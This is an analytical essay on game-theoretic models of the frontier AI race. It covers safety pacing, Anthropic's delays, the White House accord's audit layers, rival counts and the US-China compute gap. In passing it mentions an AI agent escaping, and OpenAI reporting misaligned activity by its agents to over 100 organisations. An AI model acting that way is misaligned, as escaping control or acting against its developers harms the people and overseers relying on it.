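Fudenberg and Koh use an example with the same *α*, *β* and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a lead of 0.1. The leader's payoff is its expected discounted profit, measured as a multiple of its current profit rate.

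If both firms race, the leader gets 1 ÷ (*r* − *α* + *β* + 0.9), or 0.3448. Suppose the leader instead slows to the speed of safety while its rival continues to race. The lead shrinks by 0.5 per unit of time, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units. If the rival still doesn't slow down, the leader starts racing again, now without a lead. It has earned 0.1504 during the safe interval and can expect another 0.1892 afterwards, a total of 0.3396, so the short period of safety doesn't quite make up for losing the lead.

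The same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival joins in once it has caught up, because both firms pace safely from then on. By slowing down, the leader would lose about 0.005 if the rival kept racing and gain about 0.025 if the rival joined. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join.

Anthropic has described the risk of acting alone in similar terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei recommended, is what one would expect from a company that loses more by slowing alone than by slowing with others. The model can't explain all of Anthropic's behaviour, though. Amodei describes the delays as a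 way to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, and they may also help it recruit staff or win over legislators.

### How the size of the lead changes the choice

Under the pacing strategy, the follower always races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the leader's capability determines the hazard. The follower also has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. Only the leader has to decide whether to race on or wait.

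It can also race for a while and wait later. Starting at distance *D* above safety with a lead of *G*, its payoff per unit of current profit is

*R(D) + the largest available value of W × [C(d, G) − R(d)], or R(D) alone if no such value is positive*

Here *R* is the payoff from racing forever, *d* is the distance above safety at which the leader stops racing, and *C* is the payoff from waiting from that point on. The weight *W* accounts for discounting, growth and the chance of surviving until then. The lead *G* affects only *C*, which falls as *G* rises because the leader has to hold back alone for longer before the rival catches up and joint pacing begins.

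The next table applies this to the example, with the leader at the safety threshold. Racing forever pays 0.345 at every lead.

| Lead | Time until the rival catches up | Payoff from waiting if the rival then paces | Payoff from waiting if the rival keeps racing | Chance of the rival pacing that makes waiting worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
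| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.335 | None is high enough |

Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever than by waiting, even if it is certain its rival will cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a leader at a given distance above safety, a wider lead can cause it to keep racing instead of waiting, but never the reverse. But if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold waits no matter how wide its lead is.

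The figure of 0.29 can't be converted into months for real developers because the parameters are only illustrative. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, a rate of 3 per unit of time would make each unit 30 years long.

The leader's best choice also depends on how far it is above the safety threshold. In the paper's phase diagram, which maps that choice for each lead and distance, the leader waits only near the threshold. Further out, waiting for safety to catch up would mean too long a period of danger and lost growth, so the leader races on. In this model, a call for restraint can therefore come too late to work. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's other values, two tied firms would pause only within a distance of about 0.06. At a distance of 0.05, they would pause for 0.1 units of time, with about a 9% chance of disaster before safety caught up.

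If the hazard grows with distance above the safe level, a leader slightly above that level may also race briefly before it pauses, because the extra danger is small at first and the leader gains some capability before it lets its rival catch up.

A larger lead has nearly the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a leader can use a long lead to take precautions and still finish first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so waiting means giving up the whole lead, which takes longer when the lead is larger. If companies a few months apart expect to compete for many years, their closeness makes the pacing in Amodei's plan easier. If they expect recursive self-improvement to soon give a permanent advantage to whoever achieves it first, Armstrong and colleagues' model is probably the better guide, and close rivals would be the least careful.

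### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Pacing depends on firms expecting that speeding up will set off a race, so it is harder to sustain when progress stays hidden inside a company. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. During the lag, rivals can't see the model, and it doesn't earn profits or create danger.

A firm that breaks the agreement can race undetected for a lag of *L* units of time and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). Its rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's other values, cheating yields about 0.345 if the lag is close to zero, 0.382 if it is 0.3 and 0.410 if it is 1, while keeping to the agreement yields 0.400. Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61. Above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter because even undetected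 racing isn't worth the danger.

Embedded evaluators could do more than catch accidents. By reporting on a company's internal models, they could help others discover cheating sooner and make an agreement to pace development easier to keep. They would have to report to someone who could respond, because a report that only the company reads wouldn't deter it from cheating.

Publishing capabilities could still backfire between close rivals, as it does in some of the one-shot race models. An evaluator could reduce that risk by confirming only that a company is keeping to an agreed pace. Real verification would be messier than in the model, where everyone eventually learns each firm's exact capability.

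### The weak link is the fastest developer

The hazard depends only on the most advanced developer, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 10, 8 and 5, and each one's restraint is how far its capability falls below 12. Their restraint is then 2, 4 and 7, and the smallest value sets the danger for everyone, so a year-long pause by the developer at 5 makes nobody safer.

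The developer with the weakest safeguards against misuse often had little to spend, and a richer rival could gain by paying to improve them. Pacing requires restraint from a developer that moves too fast, so giving compute to a poorer developer that lags behind does not help. The developer moving too fast may not have the largest endowment. Anthropic was probably third in compute at the end of 2025, yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) described it as winning the race by September 2026.

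The leader in the example would be more willing to wait if its lead were narrower, but it still wouldn't give the lead away. Suppose both firms would earn profit at a rate of 1 if they were tied at the leader's present capability. The leader's expected payoff is then about 0.409 with a lead of 0.1, which it lets the rival close, and 0.400 with no lead. The larger profits it earns while the rival catches up are worth slightly more than starting joint pacing earlier.

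Stanton quotes Amodei's version of the weakest-link argument, that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if most of the others operated safely. In the model, however, a company that is far behind can refuse to slow down without adding to the danger until it catches up. This may understate the danger from laggards in practice, because both firms in the model have the same safety threshold, while a real laggard's AI systems can be less safe than the leader's at the same level of capability.

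Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, partly because job candidates tell the companies they reject which practices made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that it is not worth it if even Anthropic's practices fall well short. If the most advanced developer determines the level of danger, Mowshowitz has a point, because good practices have to improve safety by more than the leader's progress reduces it.

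### Research as a separate contribution

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow development but can't speed up safety progress, so the model leaves out much of what a slowdown is supposed to achieve. Amodei wants to use the extra time to study and align models, and Anthropic is moving staff to that work. If the model's firms could do the same, a slowdown would raise *g* as well as slowing development.

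The effect could change which equilibria exist. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.9. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, any further increase in *g* would leave pacing as the only equilibrium of the two. But the model assumes that safety advances by itself. If firms had to pay for this research, the free-rider problem would return.

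A rich company that trails the leader can't make the frontier safer by slowing down, but it can pay for safety research that everyone uses. Asking every company for the same restraint would therefore miss much of what such a company could contribute.

### Does pacing protect rich incumbents?

Many critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown mainly want to protect their position. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Trent argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse.

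Whether pacing protects the leader depends on which companies have to slow down. A rule that held every company to the same reduced speed would keep the leader ahead. In the example, a leader that stayed 0.1 ahead would earn about 35% more than its rival for as long as the rule lasted. Under the pacing strategy, only the leader slows at first, and its advantage disappears when the follower catches up. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for the industry would mostly constrain the leader. Incumbents would do much better under a general limit on each company's rate of improvement.

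The model also shows why support from rich companies proves little about their motives. In the example, two tied firms each get a 16% higher payoff from pacing together than from racing (0.400 against 0.345), entirely because they avoid the disaster. A selfish company could therefore support pacing for the same reason as the public. But the model leaves out customers, who could lose from slower progress or higher prices, so it can't rule out that a pacing agreement would also work like a cartel.

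Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company looking for protection from competitors would more likely ask for a single weak federal standard and immunity for following it. Lawfare notes that in earlier debates Amodei also argued repeatedly for sparing smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier.

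An exemption for small companies wouldn't help a new company that wanted to reach the frontier. If evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a startup earning $100 million. The government could pay for the testing or charge companies according to their size. Either would reduce incumbents' advantage without letting a dangerous newcomer avoid scrutiny.

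Karpf has another objection, which applies even if Amodei is sincere. The September essay compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. The November plan's power to block training would supply some of that threat if the plan became law.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would go further and give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would have no lead to protect, but they would still need reliable information about internal models, and much of that would have to come from the companies they were trying to slow down.

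## The White House accord of September 2026 and the number of rivals

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after calling for a slowdown, Amodei and executives from five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. A race model by the economist Li Gan suggests that the lack of a speed limit could matter, and that much depends on the number of developers.

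### What the companies signed

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The six include all five developers in the compute comparison, plus a chip company that supplies several of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

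1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

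The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text is shorter than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It has no rules on how fast a company may develop, how much it should spend on safety or whether it must publish its audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

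The people involved disagree about what the accord is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet and society, argued that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

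A White House task force oversees the accord. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
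| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies "will aim to" hold a board meeting, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and this wording is weaker than the rest.

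### A race for a prize with a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which Gan published in November 2026, covers the same period as Gan's work on funding safety compute, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, but with three equal developers side by side. Each puts 5% of its compute into safety, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute in research doubles the pace of progress.

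A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins all of them, and each contributes a third of the total hazard. A slower developer has more time for safety research before reaching each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level.

Each developer's payoff is

*payoff = exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + pΠ)*

Here *H* is the total hazard from all the developers over the whole period, so exp(−*H*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. *T* is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and *r* is its monthly discount rate. *B* is what the developer is worth without the prize, Π is the value of the prize (three times *B* in the baseline), and *p* is the chance of winning it.

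Arriving early makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(*κ*), or about 1.08 when *κ* is 0.075, Gan's value. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals would win 55% of the time.

### How much delay a developer will accept

Suppose the three developers are tied and one considers slowing down enough to finish a month later. Its profits would arrive later, reducing its payoff by *r*, or 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also fall from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If there is no catastrophe, a tied developer expects to be worth 2*B* (its own *B* plus a third of the prize), and the lower chance of winning would reduce that by about 0.05*B*, or 2.5%. For *N* developers, this second loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* ÷ *N*, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers could be worth together, Π ÷ (Π + *NB*).

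In return, the hazard falls. If every developer took an extra month, *H* would fall by some amount *V*. One developer slowing alone achieves only *V* ÷ *N*. It accepts the delay if this is at least as large as the two costs, and multiplying by *N* gives

*V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. With three developers, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, so an extra month has to lower *H* by 0.083. If speed didn't affect the odds of winning, *κ* would be zero and the hurdle would be *Nr*, or 0.75%. Under a common rule that slowed everyone together, the odds wouldn't change and the whole of *V* would count, so the hurdle would be *r*, or 0.25%.

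In the baseline, *V* shrinks as developers slow down, so a lower hurdle leads to a slower race.

| Who decides | Hurdle per month | Compute in research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

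A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt at first, but compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is larger than a developer's entire starting stock. Compute seems unlikely to keep growing that fast for so long. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months seems more realistic. It would put 7.7% of compute into research and lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

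How much the prize seems to contribute to the race depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize's effect first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% risk. If each developer first counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the original gap. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed.

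### How far to trust the figures

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into research. Gan then sets *κ* to the value that produces that share. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the value needed to explain an assumed race and isn't evidence about how real companies weigh a month of delay.

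If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were lower, at 25%, the racing hurdle would be 1.7% a month, and a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%. The contest would explain 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders, compared with 65% in the baseline. If the chance were below about 12%, no value of *κ* would fit the assumed race, because developers would put more than half of their compute into research even without the prize. The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months.

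The payoff leaves out sales during the race, so a developer in the model loses nothing by taking chips away from customers. Real companies depend on those sales, so the model probably overstates how much compute they would move into research.

### What the audits could change

Under the accord, each developer still chooses its own research share and faces the same 8.3% hurdle. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk only through safety work, for example by persuading companies to do more of it. The next table shows what happens if every developer must put a larger share of its compute into safety.

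| Compute in safety | Compute in research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers respond to the extra safety by racing faster. At a safety share of 25%, they put everything else into research and leave nothing for customers. Had they kept research at 50%, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. More productive safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but faster racing would raise it to 66%.

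A fall from 75% to about 54% would still be an enormous benefit. But the accord doesn't call for a share close to 25%, and Anthropic estimated its own share at 6% of its research compute for one week in July. Gan also notes that the model can't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. An auditor who prevents a dangerous deployment might do more good than the compute figures suggest.

If the four layers became law, they would be binding, but each company would still set its own speed. The accord could indirectly support a speed limit, since an auditor with access to a company's systems might also be able to check how much compute goes into research. The companies could discuss such a limit at the regular meetings, though Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

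### Restraint by one developer

Voluntary promises about speed wouldn't last in Gan's model, because every developer would gain by going faster than the common rule's pace. But one developer might slow down anyway, out of conviction or because its own government required it.

If one of the three cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three made the same cut. A milder cut to 10% would lower the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it. The rivals slow only a little because they still compete with each other. The payoff formula gives them a hurdle of about 7.5% instead of 8.3%.

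How rivals respond to a small cut depends on the number of developers, *N*. When developers are nearly tied, rivals slow down if Π ÷ *B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which equals the baseline value of Π ÷ *B*, so rivals don't respond to a small cut. With four it is 8, and the same prize would lead rivals to speed up if they had any compute left to add.

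Complete openness works much better in the model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also move all of them forward, and each would take into account all of the hazard it added. Developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish findings after a delay, which restores part of the contest, and they keep some research private. The hazard in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, and openness could still increase misuse because attackers would read the findings too.

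### Two, three or four rivals

In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own compute. The total hazard at a given research share stays the same, and the developers divide it equally.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute in research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
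| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the risk about as much as a fivefold increase in everyone's safety share. With more than three, developers reach the 95% ceiling and can't speed up further.

Most of this effect comes from dividing up the hazard. If each developer counted all the hazard it added, the hurdle would be 2.5% with two developers, 2.8% with three and 2.7% with four, so the number of rivals would hardly matter. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then highest with three developers, at 8.3%, and falls to 8.0% with four. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more sources of danger.

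Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals are most reckless when there are only two. In the model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make them more likely to win. A catastrophe occurs if any player loosens restrictions past an unknown threshold, so safety is a weakest-link good, set by the least careful player. With more players, loosening restrictions a little adds less to a player's chance of winning but endangers that player just as much.

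In Polborn's formula, two players are more reckless than three only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If that player values winning more, three are more reckless than two.

The disagreement is about whether an additional developer adds a separate source of danger. If every frontier model has the same hidden flaw, which becomes catastrophic at a certain level of capability, a fifth developer at the same level as the other four adds little risk, and Polborn's rule fits. If catastrophes come from separate accidents, such as an escaped agent at one company or stolen weights at another, each developer adds its own risk, and Gan's fixed-hazard version fits better. Both kinds of danger seem plausible, so the number of developers alone is a poor guide to the risk.

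### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, adding a developer adds compute to the industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider what happens when more firms share the same total compute. In that case, firms shift resources from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

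Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race. Suppose a safe win is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. The winner expects 8.5 − 15, or −6.5. A firm that drops out and lets a rival win expects −15. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather win than let a rival win.

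The same critical number of firms determines whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. If there are fewer firms than this, they use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer, so the risk when AGI arrives falls, but if there are more, the risk rises. This differs from the standard public-good model, in which richer contributors always supply more safety.

A limit on every company's compute could therefore backfire in a small market. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Whether that would help today depends on whether the industry has more or fewer competitors than the critical number, and nobody has measured the gains and losses needed to work that out.

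The researchers are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. They find that competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, and that this may leave all of them better off. A government project that put safety first could reduce the risk too, even though it would add a rival.

### Mergers, exits and wider gaps

All developers in Gan's model have the same compute, so it can't directly show what happens when one gets more than another. The model applies more naturally when a developer falls behind and leaves the race. A merger is closer to the case with a fixed pool of compute, because the merged company keeps the compute.

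If one of Gan's three developers dropped out, removing its third of the hazard, the risk would fall from 75% to 60% even if the other two kept racing at the same speed. They would also slow down, to a research share of about 35%, which would lower the risk further, to about 56%. So 15 of the roughly 19 percentage points would come from having one fewer source of danger, and about 4 from weaker competition.

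An exit or merger also changes how unequal the remaining developers are. The next table uses the five developers' estimated compute in December 2025.

| Change | Developers left | Gini coefficient | Largest ÷ smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| SpaceXAI leaves and nobody uses its compute | 4 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI absorbs SpaceXAI | 4 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| Meta absorbs SpaceXAI | 4 | 0.07 | 1.5 |

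A model with equal firms treats the last two rows as the same fall from five rivals to four. Yet one merger leaves the field nearly as unequal as before, while the other produces four developers of similar size. The second merger would be better for a weakest-link good, since the smallest remaining developer would have 1.19 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.00 million, but it could be worse in a race where close rivals take the most risks.

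The first row after "None" is also the least likely. SpaceX already rents large amounts of compute to Anthropic and Google, so if it stopped building frontier models, its remaining chips would probably go to rivals too.

Polborn lets players differ in how much they value winning, but in no other way. In equilibrium they all still choose the same level of restraint, and the most reckless player determines how much restraint is possible. The effect of a developer leaving therefore depends on which one leaves. If the most reckless developer leaves, the others can agree on tighter restrictions, whereas losing a cautious laggard reduces the number of rivals without making the rest any less reckless.

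Gan's payoff formula also gives a rough estimate of a wider lead's effect, although the paper solves it only for tied developers. If one of the three had a one-year head start, its hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 7.0% a month, and its rivals' to 7.8%. With a two-year head start, the hurdles would be 4.6% for the leader and 6.1% for its rivals. An extra month matters less to everyone when the winner is fairly clear, so this calculation supports the view that wider leads calm a race. But it assumes that each developer has the same effect on the hazard, whereas a leader two years ahead would be running much more dangerous models than its rivals.

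## Spending the US compute lead over China on safety

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, that the US has room to slow AI development because its real advantage over China is in compute. The essay responds to the common objection that slowing down would let China catch up. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and considers only the effect on national security. To slow development, the government could, for example, cap the compute used for capability research while companies keep selling and using AI as before.

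### Forethought's argument

Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Many experiments can't run in parallel, so the extra compute may make the American lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could therefore match its rival's pace with a fraction of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute as its rival for research, which would still extend its lead, and put the rest into safety and security.

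A sprint might also save no time in the end. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack compares this to a runner starting too fast.

The last part of the argument is that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many of them, which Parrack describes as several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

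### From compute to research speed

Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. A general version of the conversion is

*relative speed = (relative compute)^k*

where *k* is 1 if doubling the compute doubles the speed, and less if research parallelises badly. The square root means a *k* of 0.5, the value Gan also uses. Greenblatt's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45 when the amount of research labour stays the same.

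| *k* | US speed with all of its research compute (3.5 times the rival's) | With half of it | With 29% of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.76 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.75 | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row because two labs with equal compute go equally fast whatever *k* is. The claim that an American lab has compute to spare is therefore more robust than the claim about speed. An American lab could move 71% of its research compute elsewhere and still go as fast as a Chinese lab.

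The value of *k* probably rises as AI does more of the research. If AI systems did all the work in Greenblatt's formula, and their number grew in proportion to compute, labour and compute would rise together and *k* would be 1. Parrack also says that compute turns into speed more directly as AI improves.

The calculation assumes that both labs spend the same share of their compute on research, have equally good people and models, and, least plausibly, learn nothing from each other.

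### Checking the ratios

Other estimates of the national ratio are mostly a little lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. If Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 is right at that median, then with all else equal the ratio would be about 11 to 1 at the low end of the smuggling range and 6 to 1 at the high end.

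The US lead over China is far larger in new chip production than in the existing stock. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the US would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. China has much more compute than its own factories could supply because it also has foreign chips, so the national ratio depends heavily on how many more of them it can get.

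If both ratios are right, the drop from 9 to 3.5 means that the leading Chinese lab's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times as large as the leading American lab's share (9 ÷ 3.5). American compute is spread over more companies, and much of it is used for work unrelated to frontier research.

### Compute in multiples, capability in months

Wang puts the American lead in model capability at six to nine months. AISI's hacking tests gave a similar or slightly shorter lag. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests the gap could be up to nine months.

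Parrack calls the compute lead "multiyear". If China's compute grew fourfold a year, as the five American developers' compute did in 2025, it would reach America's present level, a ninefold increase, in about 19 months. If it only doubled each year, that would take a little over three years. But a country can be three years ahead in compute and only six months ahead in models.

A difference in speed changes the gap. Suppose the lead is six months, meaning that the Chinese lab needs six months at its own pace to reach the American lab's present capability. The next table uses a *k* of 0.5 and assumes that the Chinese lab keeps a steady pace and gets no help from American work.

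| US lab's research compute, relative to its rival's | Relative speed | What happens to a six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | 1.87 | Grows to about 16 months in a year |
| 2 times | 1.41 | Grows to about 11 months in a year |
| Equal | 1 | Stays at six months |
| Half | 0.71 | Disappears after about 20 months |
| None | 0 | Disappears after six months |

The first row doesn't match what has happened, because the hacking gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and has roughly held since. American labs may have had a smaller compute advantage during that time, or spent less of it on research. But it is more likely that Chinese labs do get help from American work.

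### Copying and theft

A Chinese lab can copy an American model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on the American model's answers. It can also steal the parameters or learn the algorithms that produced them. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study that found frontier labs were not on course to withstand attacks by a determined state. Some of the spare compute and time should therefore go to security.

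Copying also changes how much the US would lose by slowing down. In a December 2026 post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They also argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and be relatively easy to fix.

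Suppose half of China's progress is homegrown and half follows American progress. If the US halved its speed, China's speed would fall by a quarter. A six-month lead would then last 24 months, instead of the 12 it would last if China didn't slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same argument without numbers in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

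This helps only with gradual copying. Theft of a finished model would erase the lead at once, and a lab that had already moved its compute out of research would have to restart it with no lead.

### Three objections

Parrack first considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US can't. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to pool computing across the country, much as a grid pools electricity. By Parrack's figures, if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. That would leave the US with about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else.

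The 17-to-1 ratio comes from subtracting 0.5 from each side of a nine-to-one ratio, which leaves 8.5 against 0.5. This counts the matching effort only once. If five American labs each made that effort, the US side would fall to 6.5 and the remaining ratio would be 13 to 1, which is still very large.

The "small fraction" is harder to defend. Half of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents is 1 million. Matching that at the end of 2025 would have taken about 57% of OpenAI's compute, 84% of Anthropic's, and more than all of SpaceXAI's. American labs have grown quickly since, so the shares are probably lower now. But if China pooled its chips, a single American lab's safety surplus would be much smaller than 71%, unless the American labs pooled their chips too.

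The second objection is that export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. If their failure tripled China's compute, the national ratio would fall to three to one and the ratio between leading labs to about 1.2 to 1. An American lab could then spare only 14% of its research compute without falling behind. China is unlikely to triple its stock soon from its own factories, because the US leads in chip production, but it could buy or rent foreign chips.

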